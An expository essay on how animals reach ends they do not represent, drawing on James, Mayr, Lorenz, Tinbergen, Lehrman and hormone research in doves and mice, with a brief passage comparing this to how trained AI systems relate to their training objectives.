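# Goal-directedness without represented goals in instincts, drives and trained systems

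## Acting for an end without knowing it

Animals regularly achieve results that matter to their survival and reproduction without, as far as anyone can tell, having those results in mind. Swallows leave before the cold comes, and many insects lay their eggs beside food that only the larvae will eat. Biologists and philosophers call such behaviour goal-directed, but they disagree about what the term implies. It is difficult to explain how a system can reliably reach an end that nothing inside it represents. The same difficulty now arises in debates about artificial intelligence, because developers train AI systems towards a measurable result, and it is unclear whether the finished system pursues that result or something else.

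A well-known example is the broody hen, a hen ready to sit on eggs. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist and philosopher William James argued that she needs no inkling of the outcome to put up with the tedium of sitting on a nestful of uninteresting eggs. To her, they are simply the thing to sit on. A man at dinner likewise eats because the food tastes good, and hardly ever because he has considered its usefulness. James began from what he called the usual definition of instinct, the ability to act in a way that produces particular results "without foresight of the ends" and without having learned how. He also objected to naming instincts after their purposes, because terms such as "instinct of self-preservation" or "of maternity" imply that the animal obeys an abstraction it has almost certainly never formed. A cat runs from a dog because the dog has appeared,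 and needs no notion of death to do so.

James added a qualification that people who cite the hen often leave out. A hen that has already hatched a brood can remember it, so he doubted that she sits on her second nest with no foresight at all. He thought some expectation of chicks probably encourages her. This is a problem for the usual definition of instinct, which excludes foresight, because the same behaviour in the same bird would stop being instinctive once she had a relevant memory. It is more convenient to define an instinct as a behaviour pattern typical of a species that appears without teaching and that particular cues set off. Whether the animal also foresees the result is then a separate question.

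### Function, goal, drive and represented goal

The statement that a hen sits on her eggs "in order to have chicks" could mean several things, not all of which are true of the same hen.

The remark may concern the function of sitting. A trait's function is the effect for which natural selection kept it. Sitting warms the eggs, warm eggs hatch, and hens that hatched chicks passed on the tendency to sit. This claim is about the hen's ancestors, so it remains true even if all of her own eggs are infertile.

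The question may instead be about the goal of the behaviour, meaning the state the behaviour tends towards, whether or not anything inside the animal represents that state. Chicks are a less obvious answer to that question. James notes that broody hens will sit even where there are no eggs, which suggests that the behaviour tends towards something more immediate, such as staying settled on the nest.

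A behaviour's goal can differ from its function more sharply than this. Samir Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, who in 1973 described freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. Wright held that the goal of the movement is constant light, which an experimenter can check with artificial lamps, while its function is a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha says the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but he agrees that the plankton respond to light while selection favoured something that goes along with it. He is less persuaded by Wright's further suggestion that a function might be a later consequence of the goal. If a behaviour produces a state, and that state produces a benefit, then the intermediate state has also helped the animal and could equally be called the function. The hen's case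 looks like a chain of this kind. Warming the eggs and hatching the chicks both qualify as functions of sitting, and the choice between them is partly a matter of convention. The hen may also sit on an empty nest, where sitting does neither.

A drive is an internal state, such as hunger, that changes what an animal seeks and how hard it works for it. Broodiness in hens is another example. The psychologist G. H. Schneider, whom James quotes, named a bodily disposition to sit and the sight of the eggs as the two conditions for sitting. Hormones, chemical signals that travel in the blood and affect many tissues, including the brain, help produce such states. The disposition can keep a hen on the nest for weeks without containing any information about chicks.

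Last, the remark may mean that the hen has a represented goal, in the sense that an inner state of hers stands for the goal and guides her action towards it. A hen on her first nest has never seen an egg hatch, and James saw no reason to think she has such a state. She may still represent other things. For instance, she might remember where the nest is and use that memory to find her way back after feeding. So we cannot say whether an animal represents "its goal" until we specify the goal.

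### Natural selection and the two kinds of cause

Natural selection requires only that individuals differ, that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. Suppose that in a flock of 100 hens, 10 sit steadily and 90 leave the nest too soon. A steady sitter leaves on average 1.2 daughters that survive to breed, a restless hen leaves 1.0, and daughters behave like their mothers. The next generation then contains 12 steady hens and 90 restless ones, so the steady share rises from 10% to about 11.8%. The ratio of steady to restless hens grows by a factor of 1.2 each generation, so after *n* generations it is (10/90) × 1.2ⁿ. Steady sitters make up about 41% of the flock after ten generations and about 81% after twenty.

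The figures 1.2 and 1.0 measure fitness, the expected contribution of an organism or gene variant to later generations. ("Inclusive" fitness also counts an organism's effects on its relatives.) Because fitness is an expected value, a steady sitter that a fox kills in her first spring was not for that reason less fit than her sisters. The calculation includes only numbers of daughters, not the inner workings of hens. A hen that sat because she foresaw chicks would therefore count the same as one that sat because eggs felt pleasant against her breast, provided that they left equally many daughters.

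A hen's sitting therefore has two explanations, one about her body and surroundings and one about her ancestry. The best-known form of this distinction comes from the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's *Cause and Effect in Biology* (1961). Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had begun its flight south on the night of 25 August, and he gave four answers, all of which he considered legitimate. He called two of them ultimate causes because they have a history of many thousands of generations. The warbler eats insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, and it has inherited a constitution that makes it respond to certain signals, unlike the screech owl nesting next to it, which stays. He called the other two proximate causes because they act on the individual bird. The shortening days had made the warbler ready to migrate, and a mass of cold air passed over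 that day.

The first answer is a claim about past winters, which killed birds of this warbler's kind that stayed, or left them with fewer young. Starvation in the coming winter could not have made this warbler leave in August, because it had not happened yet. The bird itself needs to register only the day length and the weather.

Mayr complained that biologists had often argued over "the cause" of something when one side meant a proximate cause and the other an ultimate one. He illustrated this with a passage from the physiologist Jacques Loeb. Earlier writers had explained the growth of a tadpole's legs as an adaptation to life on land. Loeb replied that feeding thyroid gland to a very young tadpole makes the legs grow at once, when the animal could not possibly live on land. The two accounts are compatible, although Loeb presented his reply as a refutation. Thyroid tissue supplies the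 hormone that triggers the growth, and life on land may still be why frogs evolved to respond to it.

Later biologists have kept the distinction but criticized the term "ultimate". According to a *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, Haig argues that it blurs two contrasts, one between immediate and historical causes and the other between mechanism and adaptive function. How a trait came to exist is a different question from what it is for, and the answer to the first need not involve selection. Laland and colleagues, in *More on how and why* (2013), agree that the term has become a hindrance and prefer to speak separately of mechanism, function and evolutionary history. The criticism is fair, but Mayr was still right to warn that an account of why sitting was useful to past hens does not describe what moves a present hen.

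Mayr held that a migrating bird acts purposively because it carries an inherited program, and that this purposiveness is purely mechanical, no different in kind from a computer's. He concluded that natural selection itself is not purposive in any sense. It has improved the programs over time, but no ancestor or outside agency was trying to improve them.

### Aristotle's swallows and Schopenhauer's lovers

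The puzzle is much older than evolutionary theory. In the fourth century BC, Aristotle noted that people wonder whether spiders and ants work by intelligence or by some other faculty, since these animals neither inquire nor deliberate. He thought that swallows build nests, and plants grow leaves to shade their fruit, for the sake of an end that belongs to their nature. He argued that acting for an end does not require deliberation, because a craft does not deliberate either, and that if the art of shipbuilding were in the wood, ships would come about by nature.

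Aristotle also considered a rival account, in which teeth grow as they do from necessity, and creatures whose parts happened to fit together survived while the others perished. He rejected it because teeth come up in the right arrangement always or nearly always, and coincidences do not recur like that. He concluded that what comes about regularly must be for an end. But as the flock of hens shows, a variation can arise by accident and then become regular through selection and inheritance, without any end governing the process.

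Arthur Schopenhauer applied the puzzle to human beings in the chapter on sexual love in *The World as Will and Idea*. The chapter appeared in the volume of additions of 1844, fifteen years before Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and is translated in *Essays of Schopenhauer*. According to Schopenhauer, lovers believe that they are seeking their own happiness, but their passion really works to produce a particular child, and the individual serves the species "while he imagines he is serving himself". He wrote that instinct in general works "as with the conception of an end, and yet it is entirely without one". He thought that nature supplies instinct where a creature could not understand the end or, as with humans, could understand it but would not pursue it with enough zeal. One of his examples is the blowfly, which should lay its eggs in rotting meat but sometimes lays them in the flower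 of a kind of arum, because the plant smells of decay. In present-day terms the smell is a cue, a detectable feature to which an instinct or drive responds because it used to go along with fitness.

Much of this depends on Schopenhauer's metaphysics, in which a single "will to live" expresses itself through the species. Few biologists would now say that such behaviour serves the species, though whose end it does serve is still disputed. The talk of illusion is a separate weakness, because a deceived lover must hold a false belief about what he is doing, and it is hard to see what false belief a blowfly could hold. James's diner suggests a simpler account. He likes mutton, and is right that he likes it, but he has no opinion on what his liking is for, so he is not deceived about it.

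### One sentence in three contexts

Okasha distinguishes three contexts in which biologists attribute goals. Whether the sentence "The hen's goal in sitting is to hatch chicks" is true depends on which of them the speaker has in mind.

The first is a mid-twentieth-century debate about directed processes in living things, from the regulation of body temperature to the salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. Mayr, who took part in it for decades, called a process goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint and reaching that endpoint stops it. He counted all phases of reproduction as goal-directed. By his standard the sentence is true, even of a hen on her first nest. Okasha doubts that the standard picks out a real class. The supposed class includes embryos, foraging animals and engines, which work in quite different ways, and psychologists have found that people readily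 see purpose where there is none. He suspects that if these processes share anything, it is an inner state, not necessarily a conscious one, that represents the endpoint. On that view the sentence would need much more support than Mayr gave it, because something in the inexperienced hen, conceivably her genome, would have to represent chicks. Okasha considers the idea that genes represent outcomes controversial.

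Researchers on animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal. If James was right about the first-time hen, her behaviour is not goal-directed in this sense. Whether the behaviour of a hen with a previous brood is goal-directed remains an open question. James inferred from the general effects of memory that she expects chicks, but he reported no experiment. Settling the question would require a test of what guides her behaviour.

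Evolutionary biologists attribute goals in another way when they say that swallows migrate because they want to escape the cold, or that a worker honeybee eats the eggs of other workers because she wants the queen's offspring to be reared instead. Okasha writes that the bee "does not really want anything" and obeys her hormonal impulses. The statement about her wants is a metaphor that treats the behaviour's function as the animal's goal. He defends the practice as useful where an organism's traits work together towards its fitness, so long as nobody mistakes the function for a proximate cause. Read this way, the sentence about the hen is acceptable whatever goes on in her head, since it only restates the function of sitting.

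A speaker may justify saying that a hen sits in order to produce chicks on evolutionary grounds, then mistakenly treat the sentence as a claim about the hen's psychology. The fact that sitting evolved because it produced chicks is good evidence about past hens, but no evidence that a present hen wants chicks. James had already warned against this inference when he criticized descriptions of animals as "obeying abstractions".

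### Trained systems

The same step is tempting with AI systems. A policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions given what it observes. A training objective is the quantity, such as reward or prediction error, by which training adjusts the system. Gradient descent is a training method that repeatedly changes a network's numerical parameters in the direction that reduces its error. Training uses the objective to adjust the network, and the policy is what the network does as a result. Neither definition implies that the network contains anything that represents the objective, just as the arithmetic of the flock does not imply that a hen has an idea of chicks. For both animals and trained systems, this raises the questions of whether there can be a goal that nothing represents, and whether a system inherits the goal of the process that made it, if that process can be said to have one.

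## Instincts as chains of local triggers

James's hen sits because she is broody and the eggs are there. In the 1930s Konrad Lorenz in Austria and Niko Tinbergen in the Netherlands began to test such claims by experiment. They helped to found ethology, the biological study of animal behaviour. In much of their work, they offered an animal a dummy, changed the dummy's features, and watched which changes affected the animal's response.

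Ethologists call the feature that sets off an instinctive behaviour its sign stimulus. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, held that innate behaviour always responds to only a few parts of a situation, even when the animal's senses register the rest. Gulls and many other ground-nesting birds, for instance, will try to incubate almost anything rounded, and the size and colour hardly matter.

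Tinbergen's fullest example was the three-spined stickleback. In spring the male turns red on the throat and belly, builds a nest and drives other males from his territory. Tinbergen and his co-workers placed models in more than 20 occupied territories. Crude models with a red underside provoked far stronger attacks than lifelike ones without red. A male attacks a red belly inside his own territory but flees from one when he is outside it. The same model could provoke a fight when held head down, as a threatening male stands, and courtship when held head up, like a female ready to spawn.

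Single responses of this kind can form a sequence. Verplanck (1955), in *Since Learned Behavior Is Innate, and Vice Versa, What Now?*, describes how a male stickleback zigzags towards a female swollen with eggs and then swims to the entrance of his nest. He shows her the opening if she follows, and otherwise turns back and zigzags again. Each step tends to produce the situation that triggers the next. The sequence ends with eggs in the nest, but the male can bring this about by responding to a swollen belly and then to a fish behind him, without any information about eggs or young.

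A fixed action pattern is a movement that members of a species perform in much the same way and that, once triggered, tends to run to its end. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1958) explains that Lorenz called such movements fixed because all members of a natural group perform them in the same way, which suggested that animals inherit the timing of the muscle actions. A supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated or artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one.

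### The goose and the missing egg

Lorenz and Tinbergen's *Taxis and instinctive behaviour pattern in egg-rolling by the Greylag goose* (1938) describes the best-known fixed action pattern. A greylag goose nests on the ground, and eggs sometimes roll out. When she sees one outside the nest, she stretches her neck over it, places the underside of her bill behind it and draws it back towards her breast. An egg does not roll straight, so she moves her bill from side to side to stop it slipping away.

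Lorenz and Tinbergen removed the egg while the goose was pulling it. She kept drawing her head back to the nest as if the egg were still there, but the sideways movements stopped and her bill moved in a roughly straight line. They concluded that egg-rolling has two components. The sideways movement is a taxis, an orienting movement steered by a stimulus. It depends on feedback, which means that the goose senses the effects of her movement, here the slipping of the egg, and uses them to correct it. The other component is the pull, which continues without the egg once the egg has triggered it.

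Popular accounts of egg retrieval often don't distinguish the part of the behaviour that responds to the egg from the part that doesn't. In a student tutorial from the textbook publisher Macmillan, the goose keeps up the side-to-side movement all the way to the nest after the egg has gone. If that were right, nothing in the retrieval would depend on the egg once the movement had begun. In the original account, only the side-to-side movement responds to the egg from moment to moment.

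The goose's pull could involve feedback even though it continues after the egg is removed. Mindreadings' *Fixed Action Pattern*, an online simulation, models the goose as a control system, which acts to reduce the difference between what it senses and what it is set to sense. When the controlled object vanishes, the simulated movement continues. A heating system would behave similarly if someone carried its thermometer out into the snow, because the reading would stay low and the boiler would keep burning. The goose's pull might also use feedback from her own neck and stop when the neck reaches a certain position. So the egg-removal experiment does not establish that the pull is a fixed series of commands to the muscles. But the pull continues without the egg, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that an up-to-date representation of the egg's position controls it.

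### Gull chicks and the red patch

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red patch on the lower half. Chicks peck at the patch, and the parent responds by bringing up food. Tinbergen's 1948 review reports an early test by Friedrich Goethe, who showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with a natural bill and one whose patch he had painted yellow. Two chicks from a nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the other. Two chicks hatched in an incubator pecked 115 and 32 times. Four chicks are a small sample, but both pairs clearly preferred the red patch. The plain bill still received between a fifth and a third of the pecks, so the patch increased pecking but wasn't necessary for it.

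Tinbergen extended the test with cardboard heads whose yellow bills carried patches of different colours in different positions. Textbooks usually report that the chicks preferred red. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) reports that in the data Tinbergen first published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later attributed this to having shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and he adjusted the figures to correct for it. He then described the experiment as though he had shown all the models equally often, though he never had.

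Carel ten Cate, a biologist at Leiden, where Tinbergen had been a professor, had acquired the old data sheets and models. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of his, suspects that they had stayed in a set of drawers from Tinbergen's office that the university passed on. In a companion essay, ten Cate follows Tinbergen's accounts over the years and finds that they differed more and more from the original data, including on when and how Tinbergen did the experiment. Ten Cate relates this partly to expectancy bias, the tendency to see what one expects in data.

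Ten Cate's group also ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the models. Red came first when they showed all the models equally often, but not when they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, as Tinbergen had actually done. The order of the other models was the same in both versions. Seeing the red model more often had made the chicks lose interest in it disproportionately. Tinbergen's correction was therefore about right, although he had presented it as an observation. The replication also shows that a chick's response to its sign stimulus weakens with repetition, so this textbook instinct is less mechanical than it sounds.

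Tinbergen and his colleague A. C. Perdeck reported in 1950 that chicks pecked more at a supernormal stimulus, a long, thin red rod with white bands near its tip, than at a normal bill. The finding prompted Hailman, in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, to include a very long, thin bill among the cardboard heads he showed to a related species. The preference for the rod makes more sense if redness, thinness and contrast each add to the response and no natural bill has ever had enough of them to reach a limit. A chick that looked for the closest match to a detailed picture of its parent should prefer the realistic head. The preference doesn't prove that the chick has no representation of its parent, however, because it might represent a parent by just these few features.

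### The digger wasp's inspections

If an animal's behaviour is a chain of triggers, the animal should repeat an earlier step whenever something puts it back into the earlier situation, even if that step has already served its purpose. The standard illustration is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*, which the French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described in 1879. The female paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes into the burrow alone to inspect it, comes out again and pulls the cricket inside.

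While one wasp was inspecting her burrow, Fabre moved her cricket a short distance away. She came up, found it, brought it back to the entrance and went down to inspect the burrow again. Fabre moved the cricket about forty times, and the wasp repeated the inspection each time.

The story became a favourite in discussions of minds and machines. Dean Wooldridge, an American engineer, retold it in a 1963 popular book on the brain. Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless repetition, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the wasp in his work on free will to discuss the worry that humans might be sphexish too. In these retellings, the wasp looks like a careful mother but is an automaton, and an experimenter can make her repeat the same routine indefinitely.

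Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, reviewed the original observations and found that they did not support such a simple conclusion. Fabre had repeated the test in another colony, where after two or three removals the wasps dragged the cricket straight in without inspecting the burrow first. Keijzer also traced later studies up to 1985 and found mixed results, in which endless repetition was not the usual outcome. One wasp did repeat the routine forty times, but people retelling the story generalized from her to the whole species and left out the wasps that behaved differently.

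The exceptions could occur without the wasp understanding what the inspection is for. Her response to a cricket at the entrance may weaken with repetition, as the gull chicks' response to the red model did, or she may retain some trace of having just been inside. Repeating the inspection may also be useful outside an experiment. A cricket that moved while the wasp was underground might be a sign that another animal is near the burrow, and a second look takes little effort.

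### The spider that goes round

The hunting behavior of *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, is harder to explain as a chain of local triggers because it resembles what a human following a plan would do. A *Portia* that sees prey it cannot reach directly scans its surroundings and then takes a detour, often losing sight of the prey on the way.

Okasha uses the spider as a warning against that inference. He draws on the psychologist Louise Barrett, who argued in 2011 that simple mechanisms can produce complex behaviour by exploiting regularities in the environment. On this account, the spider moves according to whether it sees horizontal lines, and in its surroundings, following those lines is enough to take it along the most direct route to its prey. Okasha concludes that the spider is not planning, and that explaining its behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires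 would distract researchers from how it really works.

Later experiments make this conclusion look too strong. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson (2016) tested 15 species from the same group as *Portia*. Each spider began on top of a tower, from which it could see two boxes, only one of which contained prey. The boxes were too far away to reach by jumping, and the platform under the tower stood in water, which these spiders avoid. To reach a box, the spider had to climb down and take one of two roundabout walkways. It could no longer see the prey once it had left the tower, and in some trials it had to pass the wrong walkway before reaching the right one. All 15 species chose the right walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Cross and Jackson interpret this as cognition based on representation.

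A rule about the lines a spider can currently see does not explain a choice it makes after the view has gone, so the spider must remember something from the tower. The two accounts may still be compatible, because the line rule could describe how the spider picks a route while it scans, and the spider could then remember the result. This memory might represent the prey and its location, or only a direction or the start of a path, in which case the spider would represent a route to its goal without representing the goal itself. The experiment is good evidence against a purely moment-to-moment rule, but it does not show which of these the spider remembers.

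### What "innate" leaves out

The ethologists described these behaviours as innate, usually on the evidence of isolation experiments. Tinbergen's group, for example, reared a male stickleback alone until it had built a nest, and then showed it models of other sticklebacks before it had seen a real one. It responded to a red belly and to a swollen abdomen as other males did.

The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953, in *A Critique of Konrad Lorenz's Theory of Instinctive Behavior*. He thought that calling a behaviour innate only appears to explain it and discourages research into how it develops. One of his examples was the pecking of newly hatched domestic chicks. Work on embryos by the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo suggested that parts of the movement form in the egg, where the beating heart at first moves the embryo's head passively and the head later bends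 in response to touch. A chick that pecks soon after hatching therefore already has a relevant history. Lehrman said that the important question about isolation experiments was "From what is the animal isolated?" The lone stickleback had never seen a rival, but it had lived in water, with light, food and its own body. The test shows that it did not need to learn to respond to a red belly from other sticklebacks, but not what else its development required.

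Some of the ethologists' own results fit his point. Tinbergen describes experiments by Alfred Seitz on a cichlid fish, in which a male reared in isolation would court a silvery ball, but males with normal experience never courted any model, however accurate. Isolated and experienced males had the same fighting response. Calling both responses "innate" obscures the fact that experience narrowed the trigger for courtship but not the one for fighting.

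One reply from Lorenz's side came from his pupil Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1963), who protested that no ethologist had ever claimed that behaviour matures independently of experience, if experience includes every stimulus that acts on the organism. That may be so, but Lorenz had invited the criticism. Brigandt (2004), in *The Instinct Concept of the Early Konrad Lorenz*, shows that Lorenz had insisted on a strict division between instinctive and experience-based components of behaviour, with no transitions between them in either development or evolution, and that this contradicted all earlier accounts of instinct.

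Lorenz's own reply, in *Evolution and Modification of Behavior* (1965), changed the question. He argued that a species acquires information about its environment through a procedure much like induction and stores it in the genes. On this view, the source of the fit between a behaviour and the world is innate. *How not to identify innate behaviors*, a critical discussion, applies the reply to a chick that might learn to peck at red seeds from red spots inside its eggshell. Lorenz would answer that the chick must have inherited a disposition to learn precisely that. He jokingly called this inherited arrangement an "innate schoolmarm", meaning a teacher supplied by selection.

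Lorenz's reply has some force, because selection probably explains why chicks learn to peck at things that resemble food. But Lehrman had asked how the behaviour forms in the individual, which is a proximate cause in Mayr's terms, and Lorenz answered with an ultimate cause by explaining why it suits the environment. Tinbergen accepted much of the criticism, according to *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020). Instinct can still be defined as a species-typical pattern that appears without teaching, as long as nobody takes "without teaching" to mean "without experience".

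### Rigidity as evidence about inner goals

A goose pulling an egg back to her nest keeps pulling even if the egg is removed, so the pull does not depend on her registering that the egg is still coming. If a represented goal of having the egg in the nest were directing each part of the movement, she should stop and look for the egg. This inference is sound, but it covers only one movement and one outcome over a few seconds. The goose does steer by the egg while it is there, and she has to keep track of her nest to return to it.

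Rigidity is also poor evidence that a behaviour is unlearned. Verplanck pointed out that learned behaviour can be just as stereotyped and resistant to change. A man whose firm has moved may still drive to the old office, although he knows the new address and wants to get there. He has a represented goal, but it does not control which way he turns at the junction. An observer who saw only the turn might wrongly conclude that he had no destination in mind.

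So a rigid response can be evidence that a particular represented goal did not guide a particular act, but it cannot show that the animal has no such goal. Flexible behaviour is also inconclusive, because the wasps that gave up their inspections may have been tracking only how often they had just been underground. A better test would be to vary the supposed goal itself, for instance by making the burrow unfit for a larva, and see whether the wasp still drags the cricket in.

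## Drives and hormones as regulators of behaviour

A sign stimulus triggers behaviour only in an animal that is ready to respond. Eggs, for example, prompt a hen to sit only if she is broody. An explanation of instinctive behaviour therefore has to cover the animal's internal state as well as the stimulus. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists and ethologists tried to account for this state with simple, general theories of drive. The experiments that refuted these theories, along with later work on hormones and neurons, explain much about how an internal state can steer an animal towards an end it does not represent.

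### Early theories of drive

The American psychologist Clark Hull published the most influential drive theory in 1943. According to the textbook chapter *Human Motivation*, Hull's model assumes that deprivation arouses and directs behaviour until the animal has satisfied the drive. Drive theorists usually thought of a drive as an unpleasant state. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, explains that they took reward to be the removal of that state rather than a positive pleasure. On this view, a hungry rat that gets food by pressing a lever would press again because the food had relieved its hunger. The rat needs only discomfort and a tendency to repeat whatever reduced it, not an idea of nutrition or survival.

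Lorenz proposed a different model in 1950, in which each instinctive movement has its own store of energy, like water running steadily into a tank. A valve holds the water back. Both a suitable stimulus and the pressure of the water help to open it, so an animal with a full tank needs only a weak stimulus. If the tank is very full, the movement may even occur without a stimulus. Lorenz had watched a tame starling go through the motions of hunting flies in a room that had none. Performing the movement empties the tank, so the behaviour stops because the animal has carried it out, whatever the result. The review *Motivation concepts in behavioral neuroscience* (2004) includes both ideas among the major concepts of motivation, as "drive reduction" and "hydraulic drives".

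In Hull's theory a bout of eating should end when the need is relieved, whereas in Lorenz's the act of eating should end it. Berridge describes several experiments that separate the two by putting nutrients directly into an animal's stomach or bloodstream. In some studies, rats did not press a bar that delivered food straight to their stomachs. They did learn to press it when each delivery came with a taste of saccharin, although the taste alone was not enough. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk in the stomach, but ran to a place where they could drink it. Dogs that received a day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual amount and soon became obese. If hunger were simply a need that nutrients remove, the dogs should have eaten less.

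The dogs' behaviour fits Lorenz's reservoir model rather well, because they had not yet performed the act of eating. Other infusion experiments count against the model. *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain* reports that animals given extra liquid calories through a stomach tube voluntarily eat less, and stop eating altogether if they receive enough. After researchers had overfed two rhesus monkeys for a long period, the monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days. According to the model, their readiness to eat should have risen every day.

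Experiments with brain electrodes raised a further problem for Hull's theory. In the 1960s, researchers found sites in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, where rats would work eagerly to receive a small electric current. When the researchers gave the current without requiring work, it often made the rats eat, drink or mate. If drives are unpleasant and only their reduction is rewarding, a current that makes a rat hungry should be a punishment.

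Berridge describes incentive motivation, the theory that largely replaced drive reduction. In this theory, hunger works mainly by making food, and signs of food, more attractive. This explains why rats do not eat more in a place where they have often been hungry, but a signal that used to accompany eating can make them eat even when they are full. The attraction is also separable from pleasure. Rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, no longer sought food but still showed the normal facial reaction to a sweet taste. James's diner may therefore have one mechanism that draws him to the mutton and another that makes him enjoy it.

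Incentive theory can still count hunger as a drive, but it drops the idea that the animal acts to end its hunger. Berridge accepts that intense hunger can be unpleasant, but argues that this unpleasantness explains less of the animal's behaviour than Hull supposed.

### The ring dove's breeding cycle

Daniel Lehrman, who had criticized Lorenz's use of "innate", spent much of the 1950s and 1960s studying what makes ring doves breed. A dove alone in a cage with a nest and eggs does not sit on the eggs. A newly introduced male and female do not sit at once either, even when given a nest with eggs. They first spend about a week courting and building, so something during that week must change them.

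The cycle begins when the male bows and coos at the female. Seeing and hearing him causes her pituitary, a gland beneath the brain, to release hormones that make her ovaries grow. The ovaries then release oestradiol, which prepares her to build a nest. Lehrman and his colleagues tested this by separating the birds with a glass plate. A female's reproductive organs developed when she could see a courting male, but much less when the male was castrated and did not court.

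The pair then choose a site, and the male brings material that the female works into a nest. Being with a mate and working on the nest lead her ovaries to release another hormone, progesterone, which makes her ready to sit on eggs. When Lehrman injected doves with progesterone beforehand, they sat almost as soon as he gave them eggs, without the usual week of preparation.

Sitting on the eggs prepares the birds for the next stage. Contact with the eggs stimulates the pituitary to release prolactin, which makes the lining of the crop, a pouch in the throat, thicken and begin to shed a nutritious substance called crop milk. Once a male has begun to incubate, watching his sitting partner through glass can be enough to keep his crop developing. *Pigeon during the Breeding Cycle* reports that in the domestic pigeon, a relative of the ring dove, the female lays two eggs within 48 hours. The parents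 then share the sitting for about 18 days, the male mostly around noon and the female for the rest of the day.

When the eggs hatch, the parents' crops are full of milk, which they bring up into the mouths of the begging squabs. Lehrman found that doves with breeding experience fed squabs after prolactin injections, even if they had not just incubated eggs, but inexperienced doves given the same injections did not. Numbing the crop with a local anaesthetic reduced feeding, so sensations from the swollen crop seem to contribute. As the young learn to feed themselves, their parents feed them less and start courting again.

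Later research has changed the hormonal details. *Uncovering the Sex-Specific Endocrine Responses to Reproduction and Parental Care* reports that prolactin appears to start and maintain incubation in most birds, provided that oestradiol and progesterone act with it. In doves and pigeons, however, prolactin does not rise until later in incubation, a delay related to crop milk, so it cannot be what makes a dove start incubating. The review also reports that oestradiol and progesterone fall once the clutch is complete and stay low, so high levels of these hormones cannot be what keeps her incubating.

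The sequence also differs between the sexes. According to *Parental behavior and newborn attachment in birds*, oestradiol injections brought on nest building and incubation in female ring doves, but males did not depend on the same hormonal changes and relied on cues from the female. Mei-Fang Cheng revised the account of the first step when she found that a female's own cooing helps to stimulate her ovaries. Females that could not coo showed little ovarian growth even beside a courting male. The male's display may therefore work largely by making the female coo.

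These corrections leave the general arrangement in place. *Bird nest building* describes it as a cascade in which hormones and behaviours "influence one another in turn", both within a bird and between partners. Unlike in the stickleback's courtship, each step changes the bird's condition for days as well as its immediate situation. Courting makes the birds ready to build, building makes them ready to sit, and sitting fills their crops before any squabs hatch. The birds don't need to represent squabs in any of these first three stages. The inexperienced doves that did not feed are a complication like the one James raised about the hen's second nest. Experience evidently adds something, perhaps an expectation of young or just familiarity with a begging squab.

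### How pregnancy prepares a mouse to care for pups

In mammals, pregnancy can change a female's behaviour before her young are born. When a pup strays, a parent finds it by its smell and ultrasonic calls and carries it back to the nest in its mouth. Much of the research concerns the medial preoptic area, a small region at the front of the hypothalamus. *Cellular Composition of the Preoptic Area Regulating Sleep, Parental, and Sexual Behavior* reports that biologists knew this region was critical for retrieving pups before they identified neurons containing galanin, a small signalling protein, as major contributors. These neurons make up about a fifth of the region's total. Destroying them abolishes retrieval, and activating them makes virgin females groom pups.

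In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy*, Ammari, Monaca and colleagues (2023) gave pups to ten female mice at intervals before, during and after pregnancy to see when their behaviour towards pups changed. Virgins took about 478 seconds on average to retrieve a pup. On day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before birth, every female retrieved pups, taking about 40 seconds on average.

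Practice could have produced this improvement, so the researchers added two comparisons. Nine females met pups only twice, once as virgins and once on day 18, and also improved. Ten females whose ovaries the researchers had removed met pups repeatedly but did not improve. Other females became highly parental on day 18 even though they had never met a pup. The pregnancy hormones were therefore the main cause.

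To find out where the hormones act, Ammari and colleagues deleted the receptor for either oestradiol or progesterone in the galanin neurons alone. The deletion made no difference to virgins, but it blocked the improvements that pregnancy normally brings in retrieving pups, crouching over them and spending time in the nest. The mice remained poor parents after giving birth, so the hormonal events of birth did not compensate for the missing receptor. The groups had only 5 to 13 mice each, but deleting the receptors throughout the preoptic area had given the same result.

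Oestradiol makes the neurons quieter at rest but easier to excite. Progesterone leads them to grow more dendritic spines, the small projections that receive signals from other neurons, and to gain more excitatory connections. About a month after the mice gave birth, resting activity had returned to the level seen in virgin mice, but the extra connections and most of the changes in behaviour remained. Recordings in living mice also showed that pregnancy made the neurons respond more strongly to pups, and more selectively to pups over other things the mice investigated.

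That last result gives no reason to think that a pregnant mouse expects young or wants to have them. She does have a brain state that distinguishes a pup from other objects, and it probably helps to guide her when a pup is in front of her. But the hormones that produce this sensitivity carry information only about her pregnancy, and they work on a female that has never seen a pup.

Virgin females of laboratory mouse strains often care for pups spontaneously, whereas most wild virgin females kill them. Parental care can result from experience as well as hormones. *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour* concludes that experience alone can produce high levels of it and that motherhood engages the same circuitry. Virgin male mice often attack pups, but retrieve pups after mating and living with a female.

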